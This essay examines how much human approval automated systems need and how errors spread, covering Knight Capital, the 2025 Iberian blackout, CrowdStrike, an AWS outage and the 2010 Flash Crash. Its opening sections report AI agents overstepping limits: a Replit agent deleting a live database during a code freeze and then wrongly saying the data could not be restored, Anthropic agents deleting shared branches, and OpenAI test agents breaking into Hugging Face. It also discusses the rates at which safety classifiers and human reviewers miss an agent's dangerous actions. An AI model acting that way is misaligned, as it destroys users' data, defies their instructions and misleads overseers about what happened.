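Wang and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault. Assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time may therefore be optimistic, at least for some kinds of work.

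### The deletion of a live database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

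The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The basic facts are therefore fairly secure, although most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and no independent body has published an investigation. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted.

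Lemkin meant to keep the power of approval, but his instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow. The system lacked an interlock outside the model to hold commands that destroy live data until he approved them. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

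Anthropic has reported similar incidents within the company. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another incident, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes both to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

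### The case for fewer approvals

Asking for approval less often may improve safety if people stop reading frequent requests. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant approval leads to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They would place checkpoints where uncertainty is high or an action is hard to reverse or affects someone other than the user. Under this approach, an agent could read files without asking but would need permission to delete a live database. Mitchell and colleagues, who generally worry about people losing control, also favour reserving attention for decisions that need human judgment and letting people review related actions in batches.

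In the review example, suppose 6 of the 600 requests each hour are dangerous, and the company first sends all 600 to a classifier with the error rates that Anthropic reported for an early version of auto mode. That classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would flag about five dangerous requests and two harmless ones, and miss one dangerous request. One person could spend two minutes on each of the seven flagged requests and finish in about a quarter of an hour. If people instead reviewed all 600 by hand and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the paid testers did, about five of the six would get through.

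The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. Reviewers who took two minutes over every request might catch more than the classifier, though the company would need more than 20 of them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of critical infrastructure.

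Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the case for fewer approvals, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Reducing the number of approvals is safe only if the system can identify which actions need one. In the medical audits, Sonnet 5's stated confidence sent about 30% of the cases to reviewers, and these contained an estimated 60% or slightly less of its errors. A random sample of the same size would contain about half as many, but the remaining 40% or so of the errors received no review. GPT-5.4's confidence was less informative. It sent 39% of the cases to reviewers, but these contained only about half of its errors.

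A company can decide in advance that actions such as deleting data or sending money always require approval, so it doesn't need to rely on the agent's confidence for them. A fixed list of such actions is more dependable for known dangers, but a classifier may also recognise some that nobody thought to list.

Another way to ask people for approval less often is to have them approve a plan at the start. Errors do tend to arise early. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents, and traced the typical error to a point about 18% of the way through. In 72% of these runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the failure, and they usually ignored it. A person who reviewed the work early might have caught some of these errors, though the study looked only at failures and did not test this. An agent may also depart from its approved plan, yet Mitchell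 and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions.

The evidence favours fewer human approvals for routine actions, provided that another check examines those actions and the most harmful actions still require human approval. The evidence is weaker on whether people stay alert when requests become rare. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw a steady stream of requests, so their results don't show how they would have responded to one or two a day. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but people who seldom judge them may lose the skill to do so.

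A company can test its staff with planted errors, just as it can test an AI reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staff who miss an error should get a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, because managers could use the results to rate their staff.

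## How one automated error spreads before anyone can stop it

When an error gets past every reviewer, the harm depends on how far it spreads before someone stops it. Exposure is the number of people, machines or transactions, or the amount of money, that an error can reach in that time. If a system repeats a harmful action at a steady rate,

exposure = rate of harmful actions × (time to detect + time to stop).

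Suppose a hospital's dosing software has the wrong conversion factor for one drug and gives 40 wrong doses an hour. A nurse notices after 90 minutes, and staff need another 30 minutes to switch the pumps to manual control. By then the software has given 80 wrong doses. A pharmacist who made the same mistake on four orders an hour would cause eight wrong doses in that time. Automation can therefore make each error more harmful even when it makes errors less frequent.

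### When each action triggers others

The formula assumes that harmful actions don't cause further harmful actions. Suppose instead that each one triggers *g* others on average, and that these trigger more in turn. Starting from a single action, the total after *n* rounds is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *gⁿ*.

| Actions that each one triggers (*g*) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
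| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 2,047 | About 2.1 million |

If exposure grows at a steady rate, stopping the error in half the time halves the exposure. If each error instead causes an average of *g* new errors in the next round, and *g* is 2, stopping the chain after 10 rounds instead of 20 cuts the exposure about a thousandfold. When the rounds follow each other faster than anyone can react, the better remedy is to get *g* below 1, so that the chain dies out by itself. Real chains also end when there is nothing left to reach, and *g* can change along the way.

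### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the event in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

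SMARS took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges until they had filled the original. The fault had been building up for nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted the shares already traded. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete, and nobody retested it.
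3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the results.

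Knight installed the code over several days without discovering the mistake, probably because no orders used the flag until the programme began. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions, or about 19,000 for each order. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. Other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

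### The warnings and the attempted repair

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Pre-market orders had triggered them. The first email arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened, about twice as long as the event lasted. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

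When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly identify the cause, because the account collected positions from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected and kept sending orders.

In one attempt to stop the error, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This was a reasonable guess, since the new code was the most obvious recent change. But the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so new customer orders now activated it there too. If the orders were spread evenly, up to eight times as many would have reached faulty code as before.

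Staff could have disconnected SMARS to stop the unwanted orders without understanding the fault, although this would also have interrupted legitimate trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### The missing controls and the Market Access Rule

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, its order router. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so these checks found no errors. The error arose inside the router, and the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls between the router and the market.

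| Control | What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing orders that leave the router with those that enter | Nothing sufficient | No program noticed that 212 orders had become millions |
| Price limit | A limit of 9.5% from the best quoted price | It did not cover these 212 orders, which arrived before the opening |
| Position limit | $2 million on the account that received the unwanted shares | Exceeding it did not stop new orders |
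| Capital limit for the whole firm | No automatic limit | The router could keep trading whatever the firm's total risk |
| Monitoring screen | A display of positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged in heavy trading |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that rate they would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second. Even an automatic stop set at $100 million would have triggered after about 40 seconds. With that stop, Knight would have lost around $7 million instead of $460 million, assuming the loss was proportional to the positions.

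SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, already required controls of this kind. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to:

- prevent orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance, and
- prevent erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed price or size limits, singly or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates.

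The broker must also document its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

Because the rule uses the word "prevent", a screen that shows positions after the trades cannot satisfy it, however closely someone watches. The rule in effect requires an automatic checkpoint just before orders leave the firm, because a person cannot examine well over a thousand orders a second.

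Knight assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty.

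The SEC argued that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the loss. That is plausible, though a second technician might have relied on the same incomplete list of servers. Comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it is a stronger safeguard because it does not depend on anyone foreseeing the cause.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

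Knight's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect one router, but grid operators had little more than a minute when the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. Over 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The collapse began with voltage that was too high. Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, so the voltage rises if that equipment disconnects.

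ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member investigation in March 2026. In the half hour before the blackout, power, voltage and frequency twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and changed how power flowed through the network. This stopped the swings but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Just before 12:32, the voltage was still within the normal range. This timeline combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with Power Magazine's account.

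| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises at many points; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW) and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
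| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| About 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The grid lost synchronism only 22 seconds after the first major disconnection. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused other plants to disconnect. This is a chain with *g* above 1, so the simple exposure formula does not apply. The losses also accelerated. No other major loss occurred for 19 seconds after the first, and then the grid lost more than four times as much generation as in the first loss in about two seconds.

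The Spanish grid had very little room for voltage to rise. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) networks between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which a plant could disconnect, and some plants had no margin.

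Spain also had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had reasonably disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings had made the voltage too low. To reconnect them by hand, staff had to notice the voltage rising, choose which reactors to use and switch them on. They had 57 seconds between the start of the rapid rise and the first major disconnection. The investigators recommended controlling the reactors automatically.

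Most Spanish renewable plants could not help either, because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output instead of responding to the voltage. When they produced less, they absorbed less, which made the problem worse. Several large conventional plants also provided less voltage support than they should have, and they faced no financial penalty for this.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that events had far exceeded the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component. Red Eléctrica was partly responsible for voltage control, so it has an interest in this explanation. Digital Substation reports that the grid had met the criterion all morning. But the criterion is a poor guide to this kind of event because it covers the loss of only one component at a time, and high voltage can disconnect many plants.

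### Protection that worked and protection that did not

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers in an emergency, worked as designed. It responds to falling frequency, a sign that the grid has too little generation. Here, high voltage had caused the shortage, so disconnecting customers could not remove the cause. It could also raise the voltage further, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power. Power Magazine reports that the panel found that the load shedding met requirements but was not equipped to prevent such a collapse. According to the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

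The protection on the lines to France also worked. It cut the connection when Spain lost synchronism, which kept the disturbance from spreading. Only a small part of south-west France lost power, and only briefly.

Overvoltage protection disconnects a power plant to keep high voltage from damaging its equipment. At some plants, the owners had set it to act at a lower voltage than required, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least 10 disconnections did not meet the requirements.

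A few wrong settings can cause correctly set plants to disconnect too. Suppose five plants should all stay connected until the voltage reaches 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. If all five are set correctly, a rise to 436 kV disconnects none of them. But if the owners of two plants have set their protection to disconnect at 436 kV, those two disconnect, the voltage reaches 440 kV, and the other three disconnect as they should.

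Nobody knows how much of the real cascade had this cause. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the early losses disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners had no fault records to provide. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to put events in exact order. Even the first disconnection is hard to judge. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the main grid was at 417.9 kV at that moment, within the normal European range, but the protection was measuring voltage on the other side of the transformer.

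Some official thresholds also assume slower events. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts this as a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, and the grid collapsed before then.

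### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. A faulty Falcon update crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a file that called for 21 inputs when the program reading it had only 20.

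Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tests new versions of the program extensively, including with Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, it sends out small files that describe suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. It treats these files as configuration data, not code, so it can send them out quickly when attackers change their methods.

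In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. At first every rule accepted any value for the 21st input (a wildcard), so the program did not need to read it and the mismatch did no harm. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for that input. When the program tried to read it, it went past the end of the list into other memory and crashed Windows.

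CrowdStrike had carried out several checks, all of which missed the mismatch:

- The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard for the 21st input.
- A stress test used a rule that matched any value.
- Several earlier rules had worked on customers' machines, but they too had wildcards in that position.
- An automatic validator examined the new file, but it relied on the definition with 21 inputs and so approved a file that the program could not handle.

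These checks were far from independent. None of the tests or earlier releases included the one condition that mattered, and the validator used the same mistaken definition as the file it was checking. Microsoft's certification could not catch the error because it covered the program only with the files that existed at the time, and a new file later changed what the program did.

CrowdStrike did not test the new file in the program that would read it. Such a test would probably have revealed the crash at once. The program also lacked a bounds check, a simple test of whether the requested input exists. That check would have been a last checkpoint on every machine. Finally, CrowdStrike did not use a staged release, in which a few machines receive a change first.

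This account comes from CrowdStrike, the company responsible, which had an interest in presenting the failure as an unlucky combination of circumstances. The technical explanation is still convincing, because the data it published from a crashed machine show a list of 20 valid addresses followed by a 21st that pointed to no valid memory.

### Why withdrawing the update did not repair the machines

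CrowdStrike withdrew the file the same day, which protected machines that had not yet received it, but the crashed machines already had it on their disks. Falcon's driver, the part that runs in the kernel, loads early when Windows starts, to detect malicious programs that also start early. An affected machine therefore tended to read the bad file and crash again before it could download a corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines restarting repeatedly. Someone usually had to start each machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

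CrowdStrike distributed the faulty update automatically, but people had to repair the crashed machines one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online had returned to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the affected machines recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

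The exposure formula gives only the number of machines reached. The total harm from a failure like this depends on that number multiplied by how long each machine stays out of use. Withdrawing the file limits how many machines are reached but does not shorten the time each one is out of use.

### Speed, reversibility and the last effective checkpoint

| | Knight Capital | Iberian grid | CrowdStrike |
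|---|---|---|---|
| How the error spread | The router repeated orders | Each disconnection made others more likely | Millions of machines received the same file |
| Speed | 45 minutes | 22 seconds from the first major disconnection to the loss of synchronism | Each machine crashed the next time it applied the rule |
| What remained afterwards | Billions of dollars in unwanted positions | Up to 12 hours without power in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain | Machines out of use until someone repaired them |
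| Last effective checkpoint | Disconnecting the router | Connecting more reactors, probably before the rapid rise at 12:32 | Testing the file before its release |

Knight's error spread slowly enough for people to stop it, and each minute saved would have reduced the unwanted positions. The firm could disconnect the router but had no rule for when to do so. Faster human reactions would have helped much less in Spain, where the useful decisions were about margins, settings and automatic controls that engineers could have put in place months earlier. At CrowdStrike, withdrawing the update sooner would have spared some machines, but those already affected would still have needed repair.

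Knight and the grid operators at least saw the problem as it happened. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, and OpenAI identified their role only about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The speed of each failure also did not predict how hard it was to reverse. Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, but only at market prices, which is where its loss came from. In Spain, several attempts to restart parts of the grid without outside power failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The transmission system was fully restored at about 4 a.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after a collapse that had taken less than two minutes.

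## Pauses, staged release and automatic stops

Knight Capital's router kept trading for 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault, because no automatic control stopped it. Designers can build a stop, or at least a delay, into a process in advance. The main designs differ in what triggers them and in what happens if nobody responds.

| Design | Trigger | What it holds | Who or what releases it | If nobody acts | How it fails |
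|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold point | The process reaches a named step | That step | A person or program with the authority | The step does not happen | Approval becomes routine or out of date |
| Veto window | The system announces an action | The action, for a fixed time | A timer, unless someone objects | The action goes ahead | The window closes before anyone has reviewed the action |
| Rate limit | Actions exceed a set number per minute | The excess | The clock | The excess waits or fails | It blocks a genuine surge, or lets slow harm continue |
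| Loss limit | Total loss or volume reaches a set amount | All further actions | A person, after an examination | The system stays stopped | It measures the wrong thing or isn't connected to the stop |
| Circuit breaker | A sudden change, such as a fall in prices | All trading in a share or market | Usually a timer | Trading resumes | People rush to act before it triggers |
| Staged release | A change is ready for more machines | The change, for the remaining machines | Test results, or a person who has read them | The change goes no further | The fault appears only after the last stage |

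### Hold points and veto windows

Suppose a company's software pays suppliers, and a manager who checks messages every four hours reviews large payments. With a hold point, a payment waits two hours on average before the manager sees it, but none leaves without a review. With a one-hour veto window, a payment leaves after an hour unless the manager stops it, and the manager checks messages within that hour only a quarter of the time. If judging a payment takes 15 minutes, the manager has to see it in the first 45 minutes to stop it in time, which happens about 19% of the time.

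The company would need a veto window of four and a quarter hours for the manager to have time to review every payment. Payments would then wait longer than under the hold point, where the average wait is two and a quarter hours, including the review. Veto windows therefore make most sense when someone is already watching or when people can undo the action afterwards.

Both designs assume that waiting is safe. It was dangerous in the Tempe crash, where Uber's system delayed braking.

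Circumstances can also change during the wait, so a hold point can leave an approval out of date by the time the action occurs. An outdated approval caused a large outage at Amazon in October 2025, although in that case a program, not a person, had made the check.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates its name into the addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the service has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS automated their upkeep. A program called the planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the enactor, work independently in separate locations to apply the plans.

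On the night of 19 October, two enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it.
2. Unusual delays forced it to retry several records. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans.
3. The second enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere, then started a cleanup to delete plans much older than its own.
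4. The first enactor reached the main record for DynamoDB in northern Virginia and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
5. The cleanup deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every address from the record.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB through that record. The deletion also left the automation in an inconsistent state that prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to make the repair by hand. They found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB had trouble until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began.

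The first enactor's check was correct when it was made. AWS ran three enactors so that the failure of one would not stop updates, but the outage came from an interaction between two working enactors. Perrow had warned that extra safeguards add parts that can affect each other in this way.

### Rechecking at the moment of action

The remedy follows from the time between the check and the action. Suppose that changes which would invalidate a check occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per minute. The chance that the check is still valid after *t* minutes is

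*P*(valid) = *e*^(−*λt*).

If such a change occurs once a minute on average, a check is still valid about 98% of the time after one second, 37% after one minute and less than 1% after five minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a single check at the start can work for years and then fail during an unusual delay.

Repeating the check just before the action makes *t* very short, but another program can still make a change in between. A safer design combines the check and the action in one step that no other program can interrupt. Here, the enactor would write its plan only if the plan in force was still older. AWS already wrote each record in a single transaction, which kept the record consistent when two enactors tried to update it at once. But each enactor compared the plans' ages only once, before it began making updates.

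The cleanup needed its own condition, to delete a plan only if no record was using it. Either condition would probably have prevented the outage. The first would have stopped the old plan from replacing the newer one, while the second would have kept the old plan in force, so that customers received an outdated list of machines instead of an empty one.

A recheck covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Suppose a pharmacist approves a dose at eight and the nurse is due to start the pump at ten. The pump can compare the patient's weight and latest blood test with the values the pharmacist saw, and block the infusion if either has changed. It can't account for a new rash that nobody has entered in the chart. If the approval expires after a set time, however, someone has to review the patient's case again.

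The formula also gives a rough limit for how long an approval should last. If a patient's condition changes in a relevant way once every ten hours on average, an approval has a 95% chance of still being valid after about half an hour. The drawback of a short limit is that each expired approval produces another request for a reviewer who may already have too many.

After the outage, AWS turned off the planner and enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

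### Rate limits and loss limits

A rate limit slows the growth of exposure, but the harm continues until someone steps in. A loss limit caps the total harm even if nobody notices the problem. In the earlier example of dosing software that gave 40 wrong doses an hour for two hours, a limit of 10 doses an hour would have reduced the number of wrong doses from 80 to at most 20. It would also have delayed correct doses for other patients.

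A loss limit is harder to design for the hospital's dosing software, because the software cannot detect that the doses are wrong. The hospital would have to measure something else, such as how much of the drug each ward uses in a day. Knight Capital's positions were easier to measure because they were in dollars, but its limit could not stop the orders.

Rate limits can also rescue a system that has more work than it can finish in time. Once DynamoDB was working again, Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual computers, had to regain control of many physical servers. It had so many attempts to process at once that they timed out before it could complete them, and it then queued new ones.

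Suppose such a system handles 10 jobs a second, and each job expires after a minute in the queue. Once more than 600 jobs are waiting, every new job expires before its turn comes. If the system still spends time on expired jobs and then adds them to the queue again, it can't recover, because it runs at full capacity without completing any jobs.

EC2 engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. The system had regained control of all the servers by 5:28.

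During the recovery from the outage, an automatic safeguard also caused problems. Amazon's network load balancers distribute traffic among machines, and a separate system tests this equipment and takes anything that fails out of service. The network settings for new machines arrived late, so healthy equipment sometimes failed the test. The system removed it, restored it when it passed the next test, and then removed it again. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought all the healthy capacity back into service.

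AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which amounts to a rate limit on a safety mechanism. This is sensible because a faulty check is a likely explanation when a lot of equipment seems to fail at once. AWS also promised to limit incoming work in EC2's data distribution systems based on queue length.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and an automatic five-second pause came at the turning point. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructs the day. The following account comes from the report's executive summary, as reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

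Markets were already falling on news of the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a large mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using people as well as programs that considered price and time.

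High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly, bought many of the first contracts and then began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price drops another 1.7% |
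| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and soon rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at prices that reflect a general view of their value |

Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, which owns the exchange, said that a fall of 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second triggered the pause. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. The pause ended automatically, so nobody had to decide that it was safe to continue.

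### What the five-second pause did and did not prove

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with ultimately leading to the rally. The regulators' staff made the more limited claim that selling pressure partly eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds. They concluded that a pause can be an effective way to give traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset.

The timing fits this explanation, but there is no comparable market without a pause to compare it with. The E-Mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes, so the lower price might have brought buyers back anyway. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides based on detailed trading records, attributes the recovery to longer-term buyers who eventually stepped in. This doesn't contradict the regulators' account, since a pause could have given those buyers the time they needed.

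The pause worked even though the original seller kept selling. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. The more urgent problem was therefore probably a lack of buyers.

Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a market crash, so the pause probably helped mainly the trading programs and any traders who already knew what they wanted to do. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators later judged that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event.

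The pause covered only futures. At about the same time, a second crisis began in individual shares, where trading firms' own pauses made things worse. Many firms had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move so that people could assess the situation. Staff then had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their systems could cope. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of the shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

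Each firm's decision was reasonable, but the market stayed open while buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with token offers that nobody had expected anyone to accept. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled these trades.

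When trading firms pause individually, the remaining orders still go through, but at worse prices because fewer firms are left to trade with. An exchange can avoid this by halting the whole market, so that buyers and sellers stop at the same time.

A month later, the SEC approved common pauses for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A later system uses price bands instead. Moise (2023) explains that when one side of the market for a share moves outside its band, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If orders have not brought it back by then, trading stops for five minutes and resumes with an auction. The limit state is for momentary shortages of buyers or sellers, and the pause allows for real changes in value.

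### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

The US also has circuit breakers for the whole market. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) lists the thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. For most of the day, the first two each stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market until the next day.

People who know a halt is coming may act before it starts. An investor who might need to sell in the next 15 minutes has a reason to sell now, and such sales push the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a mathematical model of a market. In the model, trading increases as prices approach the threshold, and prices become much more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also presents market data that support these predictions. MIT Sloan's summary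 adds that volatility rises at an accelerating rate as the price nears the threshold.

The data are harder to interpret than the model because a market close to triggering a halt has already fallen a long way and is often volatile for reasons other than the approaching halt, including the news that caused the fall.

China's stock market circuit breaker of January 2016 is the best-known case of one that appeared to backfire. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies rose or fell more than 5%, and the market closed for the day if the change passed 7% (BOFIT, 2016).

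The rules took effect on 4 January. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that the first halt came at around 1:13 p.m. and that prices plunged as soon as trading resumed. The market then closed for the day. On 7 January, the breaker closed the market again less than half an hour after it opened. That time included a 15-minute halt, so investors had been able to trade for less than 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

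The small gap between the thresholds is a plausible reason for the rush to sell. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. The equivalent gap in the US is 13 points. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) said the Chinese thresholds were too low and too close together.

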